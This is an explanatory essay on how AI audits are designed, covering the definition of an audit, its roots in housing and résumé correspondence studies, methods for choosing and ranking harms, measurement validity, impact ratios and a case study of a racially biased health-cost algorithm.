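# How AI audits are designed: choosing the harm, the system and the auditor

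## What an AI audit is and where the method comes from

An AI audit is an independent assessment of a specific AI system against stated expectations, done so that someone is held accountable for what the auditor finds. Journalists, academics, regulators, consultancies and companies' own staff all audit AI systems, including software that scores job applicants, social media feeds and the large models behind chatbots. Some auditors act on their own initiative, while others work under a legal mandate. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

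People use the word "audit" loosely. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observed that it had come to mean almost any empirical study of an algorithm. This is a problem for anyone who relies on an audit, because a company that advertises one may have opened its systems to a sceptical outsider or may have asked its own engineers to fill in a checklist.

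### What the definition rules out

The definition above follows Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) in *AI auditing*. They used it to screen computing research from 2018 to 2022 and found 341 academic studies that qualified. The definition has four parts, each of which narrows what counts as an audit.

Independence means separation from the people who built the system, but not necessarily from the company. Birhane and colleagues accept a team employed by the company if the team or its process is separate from the engineering. Others are stricter. In *Auditing Algorithms*, a guide for researchers, Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) treat an audit as external by design, working only from what a system shows to the outside world. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, which covers the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want third parties, but with deep access to non-public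 information. An auditor who met one of these stricter definitions would fail the other. The wider definition therefore seems preferable, because it leaves access and employment as design choices to debate in each case.

An audit must target a specific, existing system. A researcher who trains a toy model to show that such models could discriminate is not doing an audit, because they aren't examining anyone's actual system. Auditors can sometimes examine a stand-in for the target. For example, one audit of Proctorio, an exam-monitoring product, examined OpenCV, the open-source vision software it relies on.

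Expectations can be as exact as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for comparing groups' success rates in hiring, or as vague as a published list of principles. Either way, the auditor has to state them, or at least make them clear, because no one can judge whether an error rate of 8 per cent is good or bad without knowing what rate would be acceptable.

The last part of the definition is accountability, which Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, understand as facing consequential judgement for how a system behaves. The job therefore doesn't end with measurement. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, makes the same point and warns of "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to a system that does not deserve it. Accountability is also the vaguest part of the definition. Birhane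 and colleagues let the aim be implicit, so of two identical measurements, one could count as an audit and the other not, because of what the people who made them hoped to achieve. Since accountability is only an aim, an audit that changes nothing is still an audit, though it may not be very useful.

### A benchmark, a red team and an impact assessment

A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of test questions or tasks. When a developer runs its new model on one and publishes the score, that score is not an audit, because no independent party assessed the model and nobody said what score would be too low. The score can still be part of an audit. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for better reporting of AI tests, uses "evaluation" for the assessment that an auditor runs on a model and "audit" for the formal process around it.

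The difference between a benchmark and an audit can be small. In the Gender Shades study, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* recounts, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of people with a wide range of skin types through face-classification services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and compared each service's guess at the person's gender with the label on the photograph. That is technically a benchmark, but it also meets all four criteria for an audit: the researchers had no part in building the services, they named the companies, they tested for gaps in accuracy by gender and skin type, which implies that the services should work about equally well for everyone, and they published results that put pressure on the vendors.

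Red teaming is harder to classify. Testers try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour, often by whatever means occur to them. An outside red team working on a named model is independent and has a target, but it may have no stated expectation to test. A list of successful attacks shows that the system can fail, but not how often it does or whether it fails more often than its developer promised. Metaxa and colleagues hold that an audit must be systematic enough to support a conclusion about the system as a whole. Red teaming becomes an audit if the team follows a set procedure to test a particular claim, such as that a chatbot refuses to help with weapons, and reports to someone who can act on the result. *Audit Cards* uses a broader definition, which includes any systematic evaluation by an organisation. That definition is too broad, because it would let a developer audit itself with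 the same engineers who built the model.

An impact assessment done before deployment is not an audit. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, this practice descends from environmental and data protection assessments, and the people who do it are usually the system's creators or the body commissioning it. They are forecasting how their own project will affect society. An audit can also happen before release, as Birhane and colleagues allow. For example, a separate team that tested a finished hiring tool against a discrimination standard the week before launch would be auditing it. A good impact assessment can still help a later auditor, who can check whether the forecasts came true.

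### From matched home-seekers to matched résumés

AI auditing developed from two older kinds of audit, which have less in common than their shared name suggests. One led to narrow audits that use only a system's inputs and outputs to test a single hypothesis, such as whether the system treats racial groups differently. Broad audits, which inspect a whole system against rules, came from the other.

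The narrow test comes from American civil rights work. Vecchione and colleagues write that in the 1940s and 1950s, civic groups worked with researchers to document race relations in their own communities. Residents often did the interviewing. No statute yet protected the rights in question, so the groups had to persuade people, and they needed evidence to do it.

By the 1970s there were civil rights statutes to enforce, and the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) paid for nationwide testing. In the spring of 1977, about 300 white and 300 Black testers went in matched pairs to look for advertised housing in 40 metropolitan areas (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets*, 1979). The members of each pair posed as home-seekers who were identical except for race, approached agents separately and recorded how the agents treated them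 (HUD, *Housing Discrimination Study Replication 1991*). HUD has repeated the study roughly once a decade. The fourth round covered 28 metropolitan areas (HUD, *Housing Discrimination Against Racial And Ethnic Minorities 2012*, 2013).

Researchers also sent live testers to job interviews, but critics objected that no two people are identical to an employer, however carefully a researcher matches their height, dress and manner. Testers also know what the study is for and may unintentionally act accordingly. Because testers are expensive, a study can afford only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can skew the result. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan set out these objections in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) and addressed them by sending written applications instead of people. Theirs is the best-known correspondence study, a field experiment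 in which researchers send matched applications that differ in one trait and compare the replies.

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. The jobs were in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. Most employers received four résumés, a stronger pair and a weaker pair. The researchers randomly assigned a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, to one résumé in each pair and a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, to the other. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, tested them on members of the public in Chicago, and dropped those, such as Maurice and Jerome, that people did not reliably associate with the intended race.

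Résumés with white names drew callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time, compared with 6.45 per cent for those with African-American names. A white applicant therefore had to send about ten résumés to get one callback and a Black applicant about fifteen, a gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan equate to eight extra years of work experience. The names were assigned at random, so only they could explain the gap. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 per cent for white names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 per cent for African-American names, an increase well within what chance could produce.

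This is some of the cleanest evidence of discrimination available, but it covers only callbacks, not job offers. Vecchione and colleagues call this the "thin slice" problem. They cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial additional discrimination after the callback. These studies also miss jobs that people find through friends. And the applicant's name, which stands in for race, is only one of many signals that shape how an employer sees a person.

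Résumé audits also usually can't show which individual employers discriminated. In the 2004 study, nobody got a callback from 83 per cent of the advertisements. About 8.4 per cent of employers favoured the white applicants and 3.5 per cent the African-American ones, but four résumés are far too few to tell which of those employers discriminated and which picked that way by chance. Vecchione and colleagues borrow the phrase "villainy without villains" to describe studies that go further and send the matched applications to different employers.

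An auditor of software can do better here, because a single system will answer thousands of queries. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name on Google and saw an advertisement falsely suggesting that she had an arrest record. She then collected the advertisements served for more than 2,000 real people's names. Metaxa and colleagues report that the advertisements were up to 25 per cent more likely to suggest an arrest for typically Black names. The disparity came from an identifiable system, but her test could not show whether advertisers had targeted those names or Google's software had learned which wording attracted clicks. In 2014, Christian Sandvig and colleagues named this kind of study the algorithm audit.

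The résumé experiment works less well on software, however. Many hiring algorithms never receive the applicant's race or gender, so swapping the name may change nothing even when the system disadvantages a group in other ways. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that marked down résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain", a bias that a name-swap test could have missed. Most AI auditors therefore give up the tight control of the correspondence study. They compare outcomes or error rates between groups without removing the other differences between them, so their results depend on whose data they use.

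### Inspecting records and procedures

The broad inspection comes from financial auditing and borrows from safety practice in industries such as aerospace and medical devices. The first audits under the Digital Services Act followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the techniques that come with the standard. Auditors inspect documents, settings or samples of code, watch staff carry out a procedure, question managers and seek confirmation from third parties. They may also repeat a procedure themselves to see whether it works as documented.

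Such work can uncover risks that no outside tester could find by querying a chatbot, however many queries they sent. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm without being publicly released, and that weak information security and bad management decisions also create risk.

This tradition is poorly suited to auditing a system's behaviour. Its auditors assume that a control which works on the day of the audit will keep working unless someone deliberately changes it. That is reasonable for a ledger, but not for a recommender system that responds to each user. Solarova and colleagues cite research which found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that the explanation feature existed and that its paperwork was in order would have missed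 these false explanations.

Another, older worry is that an organisation can become very good at the paperwork that makes its system auditable without improving the system itself. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called auditing "an active process of making things auditable".

### Four stages, and one hiring tool

Birhane and colleagues divide auditors' work, whatever tradition it draws on, into four stages: discovering harms, identifying standards, analysing performance and communicating results. Not every audit includes all four, and the field has put more effort into some than others. Ojewale and colleagues, who divide the process into seven stages, catalogued 390 tools for auditors, including more than 110 for analysing performance, just over 40 for discovering harms and two for communicating results. Yet the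 choices auditors make early on largely determine what the performance figures can mean.

An auditor examining the automated assessment of job candidates sold by the company HireVue might choose to look for unfair rejection of women. She would need to know candidates' gender, but might never collect data on disability. If the tool treated disabled candidates worst, she would then miss it, however careful she was in the later stages of the audit.

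Next she needs to choose a standard. If she uses the four-fifths rule, she can work from the share of each group that passes. If she instead requires the tool to be equally accurate for men and women, she needs to know how well all the candidates would have performed in the job, including those the employer rejected, and nobody has that information. Her choice of standard therefore determines which records she must request, and probably whether she can do the audit without the company's cooperation.

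The auditor then has to choose which candidates to test the tool on. A system that treats men and women alike in the vendor's historical data may not do so among the people who apply to a particular employer next year. The consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing audited HireVue's assessment in 2020 and reported no bias, but Vecchione and colleagues note that its report gave no details of the dataset behind that finding. Without those details, readers could not tell which applicants the result applied to. In a correspondence study, readers can infer the data from the design, since the researchers send equivalent résumés under different names.

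When our auditor writes up her results, she can claim only what the earlier choices support. She might be able to report that men and women in this applicant pool passed the assessment at similar rates, but she could not conclude that the tool is fair or say anything about whom the employer hired. She also needs readers with some power over the vendor, because accountability has to include sanctions, as *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) argues. If she agreed at the start that the vendor could decide whether to publish, regulators and rejected applicants may never see the report.

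## Choosing which harm to look for

No auditor can test a system for every harm it might do. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI harm as a setback to a person's or group's interests that results from the design, deployment or use of an AI system. That covers a lost job, an insulting photo caption and the water a data centre draws from a river. Most auditors therefore start by suspecting one or two harms, and the source of that suspicion affects what they find.

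### Where suspicions come from

Auditors can start with complaints, but these come only from people who know that an AI system affected them and whom to tell. An applicant rejected by a screening tool may know neither. Databases of AI incidents also include people who did not complain, but they are compiled largely from news reports, which rarely cover a product that simply fails to work for someone. Xiao and colleagues warn that the database they used, which had 1,060 complete entries, may over-represent high-profile cases. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a classification of harms from synthetic speech that draws on reported incidents, mentions people with speech impediments but does not cover the specific harms they face.

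Which harm seems most important also depends on who is reading the reports. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed publicly reported chatbot failures from the point of view of the businesses that had deployed the chatbots, and found that the main harm to those businesses was damage to their reputation. A customer who acted on a chatbot's bad advice would presumably rank a different harm first.

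In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to identify harms before they reach the news. The team, most of whom work at Google, collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and had a language model pick out about 575,000 that described harm from AI. The model then extracted short phrases from these posts, such as "API token leaks", merged the duplicates and arranged the most common into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions. The researchers compared these categories with an expert list of 24 kinds of risk from MIT. The categories fully covered 13 of the risks, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the centralisation of power. They also included harms missing from the expert list, such as gig workers' grievances about the algorithms that set their pay.

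These data are noisy. About three in ten of the flagged posts that the researchers checked were not about AI harm, and 45 per cent of the whole set was categorised as general user frustration. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. More than 70 per cent of the posts concern harm to the author, so the method works best for harms that people notice happening to them. It misses cases such as a site showing someone fewer job advertisements than it shows their neighbour, because people can't see what the site shows others.

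A taxonomy of harms can remind an auditor of harms she didn't find in the news or on Reddit, but if she relies on it, she will miss the ones it leaves out. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) based the taxonomy in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* mainly on English-language research with a Western outlook, and they acknowledge that any taxonomy can limit its users' imagination.

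Safety engineers have methods for finding harms that nobody has reported yet, and *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) considers using two of them on AI. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst breaks a system into parts, lists the ways each part could fail and deals with the riskiest failures first. The parts of a hiring tool might include the software that transcribes an interview, the model that scores the transcript and the pass mark. FMEA can miss harms that arise when every part works as intended.

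System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks instead at how a system's parts and the people around them control one another. The analyst first lists the stakeholders and the losses they want to avoid. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) extends these losses beyond death and injury to discriminatory service and social polarisation. The analyst then maps who controls what and what feedback they get. For each action on the map, she asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or cut short. For example, a companion chatbot should refer a suicidal user to a helpline. It might give no referral, give a number for the wrong country, wait until the tenth message or drop the subject as soon as the user does. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each failure and how to prevent it.

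STPA takes a lot of expert labour, and an outside auditor rarely knows enough about a company's internal controls to map them. It is also used mainly in fields like aviation, where everyone agrees that a crash is a loss. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that people disagree about which outcomes of AI are acceptable, so an analyst can't complete even the first step without taking sides.

Workshops can reveal that disagreement. Rowe and colleagues accept that such participatory work describes local concerns in detail, but they call it slow, expensive and narrow. The result also depends on who attends. Shelby and colleagues took their draft taxonomy to product managers, engineers, researchers and ethicists recruited through their own networks. These participants could judge whether the categories would be useful at work, but they were less likely to know what it is like to lose a benefit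 payment because of an algorithm.

Auditors can also ask a language model to list possible harms. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, gave GPT-4 descriptions of 514 AI technologies from news articles and asked for one negative impact of each. They rated 511 of the answers very plausible. But fewer than 1 per cent of the answers concerned the governance of AI, compared with 7 per cent of the impacts in the articles, and none concerned the safety of autonomous systems or the difficulty of detecting AI-generated content. Economic impacts made up a quarter of GPT-4's answers and a tenth of the impacts in the articles.

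GPT-4 is now an old model, and a request for a single impact invites the most obvious one, so these percentages are probably a poor guide to current systems. The experiment does show that a list can have large gaps even when every item on it is plausible. It is safer to use a model to prompt people's own thinking. Users of *Farsight* (2024), a tool that generates possible uses, stakeholders and harms for an AI product, anticipated significantly more harms than people with existing resources, and the harms were of similar quality. Many users thought of new harms by combining the tool's suggestions. For a classifier that detects toxic comments, one suggestion was that hate groups could use it to find recruits.

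### Sorting by effect or by behaviour

An auditor with a long list of suspicions needs some way to organise it. Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 works and sorted the harms in them by their effect on people, which gave five classes:

- **Representational harms** reinforce the low standing of a social group, as when an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly pictures of Black women.
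- **Allocative harms** withhold opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans and welfare benefits, from groups that have historically been marginalised.
- **Quality-of-service harms** arise when a product works worse for some groups. One study of speech recognition found a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Those whom the software misunderstands have to repeat themselves or change how they talk.
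- **Interpersonal harms** damage people's relationships, autonomy, health or privacy. A man who tracks his former partner through her car's app is causing one.
- **Societal harms** build up across a whole society, and include disinformation, job losses and pollution.

Researchers largely agreed on what representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms are. Shelby and colleagues had to assemble the interpersonal and societal classes from more scattered descriptions, and an auditor will probably find those two classes harder to define.

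In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) grouped 62 audits of public systems by what the system might do wrong. Twenty-nine looked for distortion, meaning media presented in a way that misrepresents or obscures reality, and 21 looked for discrimination. Seven looked for misjudgement, meaning wrong predictions or classifications. One of these found that, among users who were not logged in, Google correctly inferred the age of only 17 per cent of women and 6 per cent of men. The remaining five looked for exploitation, meaning the improper use of personal information or of other people's content. One of these found that Google showed different advertisements to simulated users who had browsed pages about substance abuse, but did not disclose on its settings page that it had used this browsing.

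The boundaries between categories are debatable. When a second person sorted 12 of the studies, the two coders agreed only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After revising the scheme, they agreed perfectly on another 12.

An auditor's choice of classification often makes no difference. Bandy files Latanya Sweeney's study of arrest advertisements under discrimination, while Shelby and colleagues treat it as a representational harm, but an auditor using either label would count the advertisements shown for each name. The choice matters more for chatbots. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it at first withdrew GPT-4o, an older model to which some ChatGPT users had grown attached. Rowe and colleagues found a surge of posts at that time from people grieving for an AI companion, and another in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o permanently.

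Shelby and colleagues would class this as an interpersonal harm, a loss of well-being, so the auditor would study the users. She could survey them before and after the company withdraws a model to see how distressed they were and for how long. She would ask the company how much warning it gave and whether people could save their conversations. She would be auditing how the company retires models, and might never test the new model.

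Bandy's scheme has no obvious place for the case. The company withdrew the model from everyone, and the new one may well be more accurate. The closest fit is perhaps misjudgement, if the new model fails to recognise that a user is in distress. To test this, the auditor would write messages like those a distressed user might send, give them to both models and have clinicians grade the replies. She could do this without speaking to any grieving users, and the new model could pass easily even if they were still grieving.

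Shelby and colleagues note that classifications of system failures often reveal little about who gets hurt. But such classifications name things an auditor can test, whereas she can't tell from a class like "cultural harms" what to measure. It therefore seems best to first choose the harm by its effect on people, then ask which behaviour of the system might cause it. Bandy's scheme is also biased towards old concerns, because it is based on audits that researchers had already done. It has no category for psychological distress, yet distress accounts for 14 per cent of the posts that Rowe and colleagues collected.

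### Ranking the candidates

Most auditors can afford to investigate only one or two of the harms they have listed. A common way to choose is to score each harm on severity, likelihood, the number of people affected and how feasible it is to measure. Suppose an auditor of a companion chatbot has three candidates and gives them these scores from 1 to 5, where a higher score is a stronger reason to investigate:

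| Candidate harm | Severity | Likelihood | People affected | Feasibility | Average, equal weights | Half the weight on severity | Average without feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encourages a user in crisis to self-harm | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.75 | **3.50** | 2.67 |
| Users grieve when the company withdraws a model | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.25 | 3.17 | **3.67** |
| Chatbot gives worse answers to speakers of some dialects | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | **3.75** | 3.17 | 3.33 |

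The harm she chooses depends on how she weights the scores. With equal weights, she will investigate dialects, largely because that is easy. She can put the same question in several dialects and compare the answers. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) is about this kind of audit. If she puts half the weight on severity and splits the rest equally, self-harm comes first. If she ignores feasibility and weights the other three equally, grief comes first.

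The ranking also depends on how she combines the scores. Engineers who use FMEA usually multiply them. Severity times likelihood times people affected gives 45 for grief, 32 for dialects and 10 for self-harm, because a rare harm to a few people scores low on two of the three factors. The auditor is also largely guessing at likelihood, since an audit is partly meant to find out how often the harm occurs. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) makes clear that STPA does not focus on likelihood, so it won't provide that number.

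One objection is that these numbers make moral judgements look like arithmetic. No measurement can show that encouraging self-harm deserves a 5 and grief a 3. Counting the people affected favours large groups over small ones, so a harm to blind users will tend to rank below a milder harm to everyone. Scoring feasibility even benefits secretive companies, because harms are harder to measure when a company reveals less. Shelby and colleagues warn against using their taxonomy to quantify how much harm a system does overall.

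The best reply is that the auditor has to choose anyway. If she goes by instinct, she makes the same judgements, but nobody else can see them. A charity for blind people can dispute a published score of 2, but not a hunch. This reply works only if she publishes the scores and weights and tests whether other weights change which harm ranks first. In the example they do, so she would have to defend her weights openly. She should also let other people help set them because, as *Can AI be Accountable?* notes, AI practitioners can have different priorities from the general public. Feasibility probably shouldn't count towards the total, because the difficulty of auditing self-harm is a good reason to postpone the audit but doesn't change how much self-harm matters.

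### What auditors neglect

Auditors have studied some harms and platforms far more than others. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2025) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024. More than two-thirds of the audits in every year since 2018 examined distortion, while exploitation and misjudgement remained neglected. Google Search featured in 67 audits and YouTube in 31, but TikTok in only 5, and Instagram and LinkedIn in no more than 2 each. ChatGPT featured in 7, though Urman and colleagues suspect that they missed some tests of generative AI because researchers in that area use different terms. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) has since addressed both a neglected platform and a neglected problem by auditing how TikTok profiles minors and advertises to them.

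The audits also concentrated on a few personal characteristics. Of the 46 that examined how platforms treat or portray different groups, 38 considered gender, nearly always as either male or female, while 17 considered race, 17 age, 5 socio-economic status and 3 religion. Disability does not appear in Urman and colleagues' list of every characteristic the audits examined.

The United States was a focus of 100 audits, and Germany came second with 24. English was the language of 132 audits. Only 5 covered Chinese, and none covered Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers. Urman and colleagues searched for papers in English, which could have exaggerated the gap, but they found no further empirical audits when they searched in six other languages.

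As a result, auditors can miss whole kinds of harm. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) argues that Western academics generally set the agenda, so other people's concerns go uninvestigated. It cites a study that found Google Maps shows users in Russia a line separating Crimea from Ukraine, but doesn't show it to users elsewhere. An auditor who looked at the map only from California would have no reason to suspect this. Companies fix some of the problems that auditors publicise, so the benefits of auditing probably go mostly to Western users.

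Published audits are even scarcer outside the large platforms. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and South-East Asia over ten years, although Latin American governments alone have at least 234 documented algorithms. It found no fully published independent audit from sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean.

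### Access and money

Ease of access explains some of this pattern. Anyone can type queries into a search engine and save the results, and about half of the audits that Urman and colleagues reviewed collected data in roughly this way, without imitating any particular kind of user. Only one of the audits examined a system's code. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found three academic audits in India, all of commercial face or speech recognition services that researchers can query directly. When Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, it could not get access, so it published its methodology and human rights findings instead. Access sometimes requires a court order. In Buenos Aires, court-ordered examinations found that a facial recognition system for catching fugitives had run searches on more than 15,000 people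 who were not on the fugitive list.

Access can't explain the bias towards English and the United States, however, because researchers can reach the big platforms from anywhere. Where auditors work explains only part of it. Of the 176 papers in the review, 96 had an author at an American institution, but researchers in Switzerland contributed to 15 audits, none of which focused on Switzerland.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that auditors work where somebody pays for audits, and that no major funder of AI in poorer regions makes an independent evaluation a condition of its support. Their own projects illustrate how much the funder decides. They audited a Latin American government's model for predicting risks to children because the international institution that had financed the model asked for it. They also worked with a German development programme to assess 13 systems in Africa and the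 Asia-Pacific region, including a landslide warning system and a farming advice chatbot. These assessments were lighter than a full audit, and they adapted the method to the programme's needs.

Both authors work in auditing and would gain from more funding for it, and much of their evidence comes from their own projects. Their count of published audits is therefore more convincing than their explanation for it. Even so, their experience suggests that an auditor often applies a ranking of harms only after a funder has chosen the system.

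## Turning a harm into something measurable

An auditor who has chosen a harm still has nothing to count. "Unfair rejection" and "worse service" are abstract ideas, and she has to get from them to figures that she can collect from a real system. She might do it like this for a hiring tool and for an online shop's chatbot:

| Step | Hiring tool | Shop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Women lose jobs they could have done | Speakers of some dialects waste time or buy the wrong thing |
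| Concept | Unequal opportunity | Worse service |
| Target behaviour | The tool advances or rejects an applicant | The chatbot answers a question about a product wrongly |
| Metric | Share of applicants who advance | Share of answers that are wrong |
| Comparison group | Men who applied for the same job | The same questions in standard American English |
| Threshold | Women's share is below four-fifths of men's | The gap is larger than chance would produce |

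Operationalisation is social scientists' term for turning a concept into a measurable quantity. Each step loses part of the harm. An audit that counts how often a hiring tool advances women can miss employers who then reject them, and one that checks whether customers get correct answers can miss that the answers are condescending. The final figure can have little to do with the harm that worried the auditor.

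### Defining the concept first

Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that people who evaluate AI often go straight from a vague concept to a test. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, define a stereotype only in general terms. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, so it is hard to say what the scores measure.

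Wallach and her co-authors, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, see this as a problem that social scientists have long faced with contested ideas like democracy. They adapt a four-level framework from political science. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that links the term to things an observer could see. Instruments, such as a classifier or instructions for human raters, produce the measurements, which are numbers.

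Suppose an auditor wants to know how much of a chatbot's output demeans social groups. She first picks the groups, perhaps women, people over 40 and disabled people. She then uses research from fields like sociolinguistics to list recognisable patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. Her systematised concept is the number of times these patterns appear. She decides who or what will count them only after she has defined this concept.

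The main advantage of writing the definition down separately is that people who can't read code can dispute it. A disabled reader might notice that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", a gap she would struggle to find in a trained classifier. The definition can still be poor, for instance if it simply adds up the patterns, so that a comparison to a disease counts as much as a comparison to a piece of furniture.

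Some definitions also need a number that nobody can derive from the concept. To test whether a model regurgitates its training data, an auditor has to decide how long a matching passage must be to count. Wallach and colleagues ask whether the minimum should be 30 tokens (words or parts of words) or 50. A developer facing a copyright claim would presumably prefer 50, since fewer passages would qualify.

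### Reliability and validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) sets out two properties that a good measure needs. The first is reliability, which means that repeated measurements should give roughly the same result if nothing has changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

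An auditor can often test reliability easily. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived in a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result. An auditor could have found this problem by moving the start of the window by a few days, which would have changed the figure sharply.

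Even a perfectly repeatable measure can measure the wrong thing, so it also needs construct validity, which means that the number reflects the concept. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and describe seven kinds of evidence for it. An auditor counting demeaning text could first check whether her definition and results look plausible (face validity) and whether her patterns cover the whole concept and nothing else (content validity). Her counts should broadly match those from another trusted method (convergent validity), but they shouldn't simply track how hostile or negative the text is (discriminant validity).

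She can also check her counts against evidence outside the text. If prompts that mention the chosen groups tend to produce demeaning answers, her counts should be higher for those prompts (predictive validity). The counts should also fit what people already know about the concept, such as that demeaning text often leads to complaints (hypothesis validity). Finally, she can look at what happens when someone uses the measure (consequential validity). For example, a company that blocked every answer with a high count might stop a disabled user from getting help writing about her own life.

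Agreement between two measures is weak evidence that either is valid if both have the same flaw. For example, many tools that predict reoffending are built on arrest records, so their scores would probably agree even if arrests were a bad guide to crime. No fixed amount of evidence is enough to show that a measure is valid enough to use. Wallach and colleagues say only that the evidence should be stronger when more is at stake.

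### Selection rates and impact ratios

When a system makes yes-or-no decisions, auditors commonly use two simple formulas:

Selection rate = number of people selected ÷ number of people considered

Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the comparison group

Suppose a hiring tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so this tool just passes. If it had advanced one woman fewer, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed. OFCCP's *Employee Selection Procedures*, guidance from the US Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, calls a ratio below 0.8 an initial indicator, so the rule does not settle whether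 a tool has an adverse impact.

The result looks different if the auditor counts rejections. The tool turned down 50 men and 60 women, so the women's rejection rate was 1.2 times the men's. In this case both ratios suggest a moderate gap, but they can diverge widely:

| Advanced out of 100 men | Advanced out of 100 women | Impact ratio | Women's rejection rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
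| 98 | 90 | 0.92 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.01 |

A tool that advances nearly everyone can comfortably pass the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates, while rejecting women five times as often as men. If the tool decides who loses a welfare payment, the rejection rate is the better measure, because losing the payment is the harm. For a job that hardly anyone gets, the selection rate seems more informative. Readers can calculate both rates if the auditor publishes the underlying counts.

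The choice of comparison groups matters just as much. Imagine that a tool advances 50 of 100 white men, 30 of 100 white women, 30 of 100 Black men and 50 of 100 Black women. Men and women both advance 40 per cent of the time, and so do Black and white applicants, so the impact ratio is 1.0 by sex and by race. But white women and Black men advance at 0.6 times the rate of white men and Black women.

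### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems use software to select patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the risk scores, medical records and insurance claims of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital.

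The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and the hospital used that prediction as a measure of need. The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of predicted costs, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have reported little or no bias.

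Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the scores with patients' health. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of risk. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score. This happened because the health system spends about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The software never received anyone's race, so the developer could not have fixed the problem by removing race from the data.

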